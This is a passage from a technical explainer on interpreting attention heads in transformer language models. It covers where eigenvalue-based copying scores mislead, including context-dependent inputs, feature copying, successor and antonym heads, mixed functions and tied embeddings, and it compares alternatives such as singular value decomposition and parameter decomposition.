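The distances are powers of two up to the length of the context, and the norm is the Frobenius norm. If ρ is zero, the scores are the same at all of these distances. An induction head should have a low ρ, because its match can be at almost any distance. Bento compared ρ with induction scores from repeated random sequences in four models:

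| Model | Rank correlation with induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads lie |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of heads by ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

This makes ρ a good way to shortlist heads without running the model, but Bento describes a low ρ as necessary but not sufficient for identifying an induction head. A duplicate token head could have a low ρ too, since it also matches content at any distance. So could a head that avoids matches, because reversing the sign of W_Q leaves ρ unchanged. Like the eigenvalue test, ρ is affected by adding the same amount to all of a token's scores, even though this doesn't change the softmax output. Bento expects weight decay to limit this problem.

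### Matching features instead of tokens

In large models, the two things that match are often not the same token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention scores at Anthropic using features, which are directions in the residual stream that respond to recognisable concepts. They write the vectors at both positions as sums of features, plus a bias and an error. Because W_QK is bilinear, the attention score becomes a sum with one term for each pair of components. A pair of features f and g with strengths a and b contributes

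a b f^T W_QK g

Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku on the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". One set of heads first moves information from "Aunt" to the "Sally" after it, much as a previous-token head would. However, their attention scores depend on more than position and come mainly from a first-name feature at "Sally" interacting with a feature at "Aunt" for titles that precede names. Later heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the features for names of aunts and uncles from the keys of these later heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names.

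The prefix-matching term would capture only part of this, because it compares literal tokens through one earlier head, while these features can combine information from several heads and MLPs. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", Kamath and colleagues found two separate matches in the same scores. One was between "Mary" and a feature for the token after "Mary", as in ordinary induction. The other was between features for the names of aunts and uncles at both positions.

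Their method explains the attention scores before softmax, so it doesn't directly explain why one position gets more attention than the others. It also requires training a tool to find the features, whereas an eigenvalue test needs only the weights.

W_QK's eigenvalues can still be informative in such a model. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku uses what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, which attend from the color to "banana" if the two fit. Discordance heads do so if the two don't fit, as with a red banana. The same heads distinguish correct sums from incorrect ones. W_QK's eigenvalues are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads, although Kamath and colleagues give no scores. Here the signs relate to whether two properties agree, even though "yellow" and "banana" are different tokens.

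## Where the eigenvalue score misleads

A correctly computed copying score can still mislead readers about what a head does, and non-orthogonal eigenvectors are only one reason. The score describes a head's average direct effect on the output logits, across the vocabulary, when its inputs are token embeddings. But some heads rarely receive anything like a plain embedding, some write mainly for later layers, and some treat different tokens differently.

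### Inputs that carry context

When a head in a late layer attends to "love", the vector it reads also contains what earlier layers have added about the rest of the sentence. Write that vector as e + c, where e is the token's embedding and c is everything else, and let u be the unembedding vector of "love". Leaving aside layer normalisation, the head changes the logit of "love" by

u^T W_OV e + u^T W_OV c

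M contains only the first term. If the second is large, the head may raise "love" in one sentence and lower it in another.

A later head can even reverse an earlier head's effect. Suppose one head attends to "love" and writes the negative of its embedding at a later position. A second head, which also reverses whatever it reads, then attends to that position, turns the negative copy back into a positive one, and raises the logit of "love". Both heads score −1, but together they copy the token. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because it acts like a single head whose matrix is the product of the two heads' matrices. These pairs contributed little in their two-layer models, but GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

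Context changes the vectors of some words more than others. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 800 words into the same 128 sentence templates and measured how much each word's vector varied between sentences. In Llama 3.2 1B, words that carried little information on their own varied more than informative ones, such as the names of famous people. M is therefore probably more accurate for names than for words like "he".

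How well a head's weights predict its output also depends on what the head does. When Elhelo and Geva compared weights with outputs in Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation for copying names was 0.95 whether or not the heads could use context. For producing the last letter of a word, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the heads could use context.

To check a head, one can record the vectors it reads in a large sample of text, average them for each token, and recompute the score with the averages in place of the embeddings. If the score changes sign or moves close to zero, the original score describes an input that the head rarely receives. Averaging hides variation between sentences, so direct logit attribution on individual sentences is the better test for any one token.

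### Copying for later heads

A previous-token head can copy faithfully into directions that induction heads read but the unembedding doesn't. In the earlier four-dimensional example, the head copies "cat" and "dog" from the first two dimensions to the other two. Applying its W_OV twice gives zero, so all the eigenvalues of W_OV are zero. If the unembedding reads only the first two dimensions, M is also zero, and the copying score is 0/0. In a trained head, small leftover entries in M would determine the score, which could have either sign.

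Singular values can reveal such a head because they measure how strongly a matrix acts, regardless of the direction of its output. The sum of the absolute eigenvalues is never larger than the sum of the singular values. The ratio of the first sum to the second is 1 for a normal matrix and 0 for the W_OV in this example. For a random head with GPT-2 Small's dimensions, it is about 0.2. If the entries of W_O and W_V have variance 1, the nonzero singular values of W_OV cluster around 768, while the absolute values of its nonzero eigenvalues average two thirds of √(64 × 768), or about 148. A trained head with a ratio well below 0.2 is probably moving information into new directions.

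The eigenvalue score doesn't show whether anything uses the copy. One can look for later heads that read it by multiplying the head's W_OV with those heads' matrices, as in the K-composition term. Comparing the effect of removing the head entirely with the effect of removing only its direct contribution to the logits also shows how much later layers depend on it.

GPT-2 Small's L4H7 is harder to classify. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) measured how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those another reads from. L4H7 ranked first both for receiving earlier heads' outputs in its values and for supplying later heads' keys. They call L4H7 an identity head because it attends almost entirely to its own position.

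L4H7's name refers only to its attention pattern and doesn't imply that its W_OV is close to the identity matrix. A head that attends to its own position could amplify what is there, erase it, or move it to other directions. Large positive eigenvalues in W_OV would suggest amplification and large negative ones erasure, while small eigenvalues alongside large singular values would suggest a move. Overlap between subspaces can't distinguish amplification from erasure, because reversing the sign of W_O leaves the subspace unchanged. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that information can reach later layers through the residual stream without L4H7, so it isn't clear what the head adds, though a copying score near zero would not mean that it adds nothing.

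### Copying gender, number or tense

In models slightly larger than their main examples, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words. This helps the model choose the right pronoun or verb form. The copying score for such a head can be high or undefined, depending on which tokens the head affects.

Suppose the vocabulary is "king", "queen", "he" and "she", and attending to any of these words adds 1 to the logits of both words of the same gender and subtracts 1 from the other two. M has one nonzero eigenvalue, 4, so the score is 1. But attending to "king" raises "he" exactly as much as "king", so the head copies gender rather than the specific word. If the head instead read gender only from the nouns and changed only the pronouns' logits, every eigenvalue would be zero, even though the head would be just as useful for choosing a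 pronoun.

The diagonal test helps with the first version. A head that copies gender raises a token's own logit, but the token ranks no higher than many others of the same gender. A high score with mediocre ranks therefore suggests feature copying, and the largest entries of the leading eigenvector should show which two groups the head contrasts. The second version requires comparing what the head reads with what it writes, because the two involve different tokens.

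GPT-2 Small has directions of this kind. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) applied singular value decomposition to the model's OV matrices and found directions that favor " he" or " she" depending on the prompt. Replacing the strength of these directions with the average for the opposite gender reversed the model's choice of pronoun, but nearly complete reversal also required amplifying them, in one test by a factor of 20. The directions carry gender information, but at their normal strength they may be only part of what determines the pronoun.

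Elhelo and Geva removed the Pythia 12B heads whose weights map nouns to pronouns. Accuracy on a task that required this mapping fell from 88% to 46%, while removing random heads only lowered it to 86%. Cho and colleagues found similar selectivity in Llama 3.2 1B, where nouns for people changed the representation of a following "who" more than that of "which". They measured whole layers, so the result doesn't identify the heads responsible.

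### Successors and opposites

A head can also map tokens to other tokens in an orderly way. Imagine a week of three days, in which attending to "Monday" raises "Tuesday", "Tuesday" raises "Wednesday", and "Wednesday" raises "Monday". M has the rows

(0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0)

Applying M three times returns every token to itself, so each eigenvalue satisfies λ³ = 1. The eigenvalues are the cube roots of unity, 1 and −0.5 ± 0.87i. They add up to zero, so the score is 0, the same as for a head with no pattern. A head that swaps "hot" and "cold" also scores 0, like the one that swaps the two spellings of "Hello".

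If these tokens were the whole vocabulary, centering would remove the eigenvalue 1 in both cases. The cycle would then score −0.5. The swap would score −1, because attending to "hot" makes "hot" less likely relative to "cold". In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, centering hardly affects either score.

Plotting the eigenvalues can help reveal when a head maps tokens to different tokens. If the mapping is a cycle, the eigenvalues are evenly spaced around a circle, and if it swaps pairs of tokens, they come in matching positive and negative values. But if the mapping is a list that doesn't wrap around, such as 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on up to 200, every eigenvalue is zero and the plot shows neither pattern.

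Successor heads do roughly this. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested heads on eight kinds of ordered lists, including numbers, days, months and letters. They count a head as a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens, attending to the token raises its successor's logit above those of all other tokens in the list. They found such heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The strongest in Pythia 1.4B is L12H0. In each of 64 passages with numbered lists, it contributed more than any other head to the logit of the correct next item.

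Only the lists of days and months wrap around, so even a perfect successor head would produce circles of eigenvalues for just those lists. Gould and colleagues also found that successor heads favor numbers above the successor over numbers below it. In the extreme case, where a head never changed the logits of smaller numbers, M would be triangular on the list and its eigenvalues would be the diagonal entries, so the entries for successors would not affect the score. Computing L12H0's eigenvalues could test this prediction from the algebra.

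Antonym heads map words to their opposites. On a list of 54 pairs such as "hot" and "cold", the best antonym head in Pythia 1B gives the correct opposite the highest logit among the 108 words a little over 60% of the time. Eleven of 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters appear to have such a head. In the two exceptions, Pythia 70M and 160M, the closest candidates raise the logits of words in the same category, whether synonyms or opposites. In two of four models, removing the best candidate hurt the prediction of opposites the most.

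The largest eigenvalues of these heads' OV matrices are negative and almost real, with absolute values near 1, unlike the balanced eigenvalues of a pure swap. This is possibly because the heads lower the attended word as well as raising its opposite, as L15H3 in Pythia 2.8B does. On "hot" and "cold", such a head might have the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Its eigenvalues are −2 and 0, so it scores −1 and looks like a suppression head. A head that lowers both words, with rows (−1, −1) and (−1, −1), has the same eigenvalues. The two heads differ only in their eigenvectors, with the eigenvalue −2 belonging to "hot" minus "cold" in the antonym head and to "hot" plus "cold" in the suppression head.

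This explanation is uncertain because attempts to isolate and manipulate the reversed directions gave no conclusive result. Gould and colleagues also found that embedded tokens and the unembedding use different parts of the residual stream in Pythia 1.4B, so a successor head translates between the two as well as finding the successor. If antonym heads do the same, the eigenvalues of their W_OV reflect both the translation and the reversal.

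A researcher who suspects a particular mapping can reorder the rows of M to undo it before computing the eigenvalues. For example, if M swaps "hot" and "cold", exchanging their rows gives the identity matrix, which scores 1. Counting how often the expected token ranks first is simpler and works for lists that don't wrap around. Both methods require a guess about what the head does.

### Several functions in one head

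Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of each of three names when it attends to that name, and subtracts 3 from the logit of a comma when it attends to a comma. Its eigenvalues are 1, 1, 1 and −3, so its score is 0, even though the head has two clear functions. When the two functions are less evenly balanced, the score reflects only the larger one, as with the head in the Nietzsche model that copies opening brackets but suppresses closing ones.

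Heads with mixed functions are common in real models. Elhelo and Geva checked heads for 20 relations between tokens, in four categories: algorithmic, factual, linguistic and translation. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the heads with at least one relation covered more than one category, compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. Across the models, 20% to 36% of such heads had at least one suppressing relation. The criterion is lenient, since a relation counts if it holds for 15% of the listed pairs, so a head's second function may affect only a few tokens.

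Attention head L12H0 in Pythia 1.4B has several functions in ordinary text, and no single score could describe them all. Gould and colleagues replaced the head's direct output with its outputs from other passages and measured where the model's loss increased. Predicting successors accounted for 33% of the head's benefit, copying for 11%, completing acronyms for 11%, and choosing a later item in an ordered list for 10%.

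The score also gives every token the same weight, however rare. Suppose a head lowers a token's own logit by 1 when it attends to one of the 1,000 most common tokens, and raises it by 1 when it attends to any other token. The head's average effect over GPT-2's vocabulary is 0.96, but if the common tokens make up 70% of a text, its average effect on tokens drawn from that text is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

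A simple way to address both problems is to average the diagonal entries separately for names, punctuation, numbers and other groups, and to weight each token by its frequency. An eigenvalue score for one group needs only that group's columns of the embedding and rows of the unembedding, and the 64-by-64 shortcut still works.

### Tied embeddings

The nonzero eigenvalues of M are those of W_OV (W_E W_U). In models like GPT-2 that embed and unembed tokens with the same weights, and leaving aside layer normalisation, the matrix in brackets becomes

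G = W_E W_E^T

G is positive semidefinite, because v^T G v is the squared length of W_E^T v and can't be negative. So if a head copies in every direction of the residual stream, meaning v^T W_OV v is never negative, no eigenvalue of M can have a negative real part. For example, a head whose W_OV is the identity always scores 1. In a model with separate weights, the same head has M = W_U W_E, the table of likely successors, and could score much lower.

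But G is far from a multiple of the identity, because embeddings tend to be concentrated in a small share of the residual stream's dimensions. Suppose W_OV has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it copies one direction and reverses another. The score of W_OV alone is 0. If G stretches the first direction by a factor of 10, the full circuit has eigenvalues 10 and −1 and a score of 0.82. If G stretches the second direction instead, the score is −0.82.

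In these cases, the full-circuit score correctly reflects the stretched direction's greater influence on the logits. But a few dominant directions can determine the score, which makes high scores more likely by chance. If the embeddings occupied only ten dimensions equally, a random head would typically score about 0.15 above or below zero, compared with about 0.02 for a random 64-by-64 matrix.

A large gap between the scores of W_OV and the full circuit is a sign that the eigenvalue score may be misleading. In GPT-2 Small, the two scores agree closely for most heads, so large gaps should be rare. For heads with a large gap, one can remove the few largest directions of G and check whether the full circuit's score changes much. With the effective embedding, the first MLP's output replaces W_E in G, so G is no longer guaranteed to be positive semidefinite.

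### Copying that rarely happens

M doesn't show how much a head attends to the tokens it can copy. One head might add 5 to a name's logit with full attention but give names only 1% of its attention, while another would add 1 but give them 60%. Their average contributions are 0.05 and 0.6, so the second head does more copying despite its smaller diagonal entries.

Searching by weights alone turns up more candidates than searching by behavior. Elhelo and Geva found 25 heads in GPT-2 Small and 46 in GPT-2 Medium whose weights suggest functions like those of known heads, such as copying names, but which earlier studies had not identified. They suggest these heads may be active in other tasks. Some may also rarely attend to the relevant tokens.

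Some of the copying that weights suggest does happen. When Elhelo and Geva removed the name-copying heads they had identified in Pythia 12B, accuracy on a name-copying task fell from 100% to 24%, while removing random heads had no effect. They removed the heads as a group, so some of them may not have contributed to the task.

Heads also often attend to the first token of a text, whatever it is. Ahmad and colleagues found that the strongest direction in the QK circuit of L9H6, one of GPT-2 Small's name movers, strongly favors the first token. When that direction dominates, the head's ability to copy names makes no difference.

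A better measure of how much a head copies in practice is the average, over real text, of the attention weight A_ij times the diagonal entry for the attended token. This requires running the model, but only to record the attention weights. It also gives common tokens more influence than rare ones.

### Other ways to analyze a head's weights

Four alternatives recover information that the eigenvalue score discards:

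| Method | What it recovers | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value decomposition (Ahmad and colleagues) | directions the head reads, directions it writes, and the strength of each link | little computation, but interpreting the directions takes work | features that aren't at right angles |
| Token-by-token mapping (Elhelo and Geva) | named relations, including opposites, successors and suppression | lists of token pairs and large parts of M | anything that pairs of single tokens can't express |
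| Subspace similarity (Yamagiwa and colleagues) | which heads can pass information to one another | little computation | the sign of the effect and the tokens involved |
| Parameter decomposition (Bushnaq and colleagues) | pieces of computation that may span several heads | training a decomposition of the whole model | some of the original model's behavior |

Singular value decomposition is the closest relative of the eigenvalue test. It writes a head's matrix as a sum of links, each of which reads a direction v_k and writes a direction u_k with strength σ_k. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses it this way on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The links also add up to the numerator of the eigenvalue score:

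sum of the eigenvalues = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · v_k)

A link copies if u_k and v_k point the same way, suppresses or erases if they point in opposite directions, and moves information elsewhere if they are at right angles. A previous-token head therefore has strong links whose dot products are near zero, while a random or weak head has weaker links or a less consistent pattern.

The directions with the largest singular values aren't always the important ones. Ahmad and colleagues trained a mask to find which directions GPT-2 Small needs to complete sentences about two people. Keeping about 9% of the directions in its attention heads and MLPs reproduced the model's answer 77% of the time, and these directions worked better than those with the largest singular values. The mask has to be trained again for each task. Singular value decomposition also forces the directions to be at right angles to each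 other, but a model's features don't have to be.

Token-by-token mapping is the best choice for successors and opposites because it examines the relevant entries directly. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads that map a year to the next one reduced accuracy on that task from 92% to zero, while removing random heads reduced it to 87%. To avoid choosing relations in advance, Elhelo and Geva also had GPT-4o describe each head's most prominent mappings. This method found a pattern in 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, but in only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Its results on whether a pattern existed matched human judgments 80% of the time. The method works less well in early layers, perhaps because heads there write features for later layers rather than predictions.

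Yamagiwa and colleagues measure the similarity of two heads' subspaces by summing the squared cosines of the angles between them. In GPT-2 Small, this similarity ranges from 0 to 64, and two random subspaces would have a similarity of about 64²/768, or 5.3. This measure picked out the heads known from the sentences about names better than the composition measure based on the Frobenius norm. It is most useful for finding which heads read the output of a head whose eigenvalue score is low because it copies for later layers. Comparing the subspaces of a single head's W_V and W_O also shows whether the head writes to the subspace it reads from.

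Parameter decomposition can separate different functions within one head and identify a single function spread across several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues split their four-layer model into about 10,000 active pieces, with an average of 205 mattering at any one position. One piece of a value matrix, for example, responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". The decomposition is only approximate. Using just the pieces marked as relevant raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, and a long enough search found combinations of supposedly irrelevant pieces whose removal changed the output completely. For a single head in a large model, this method takes far more work than an eigenvalue test, and the pieces still need interpreting.
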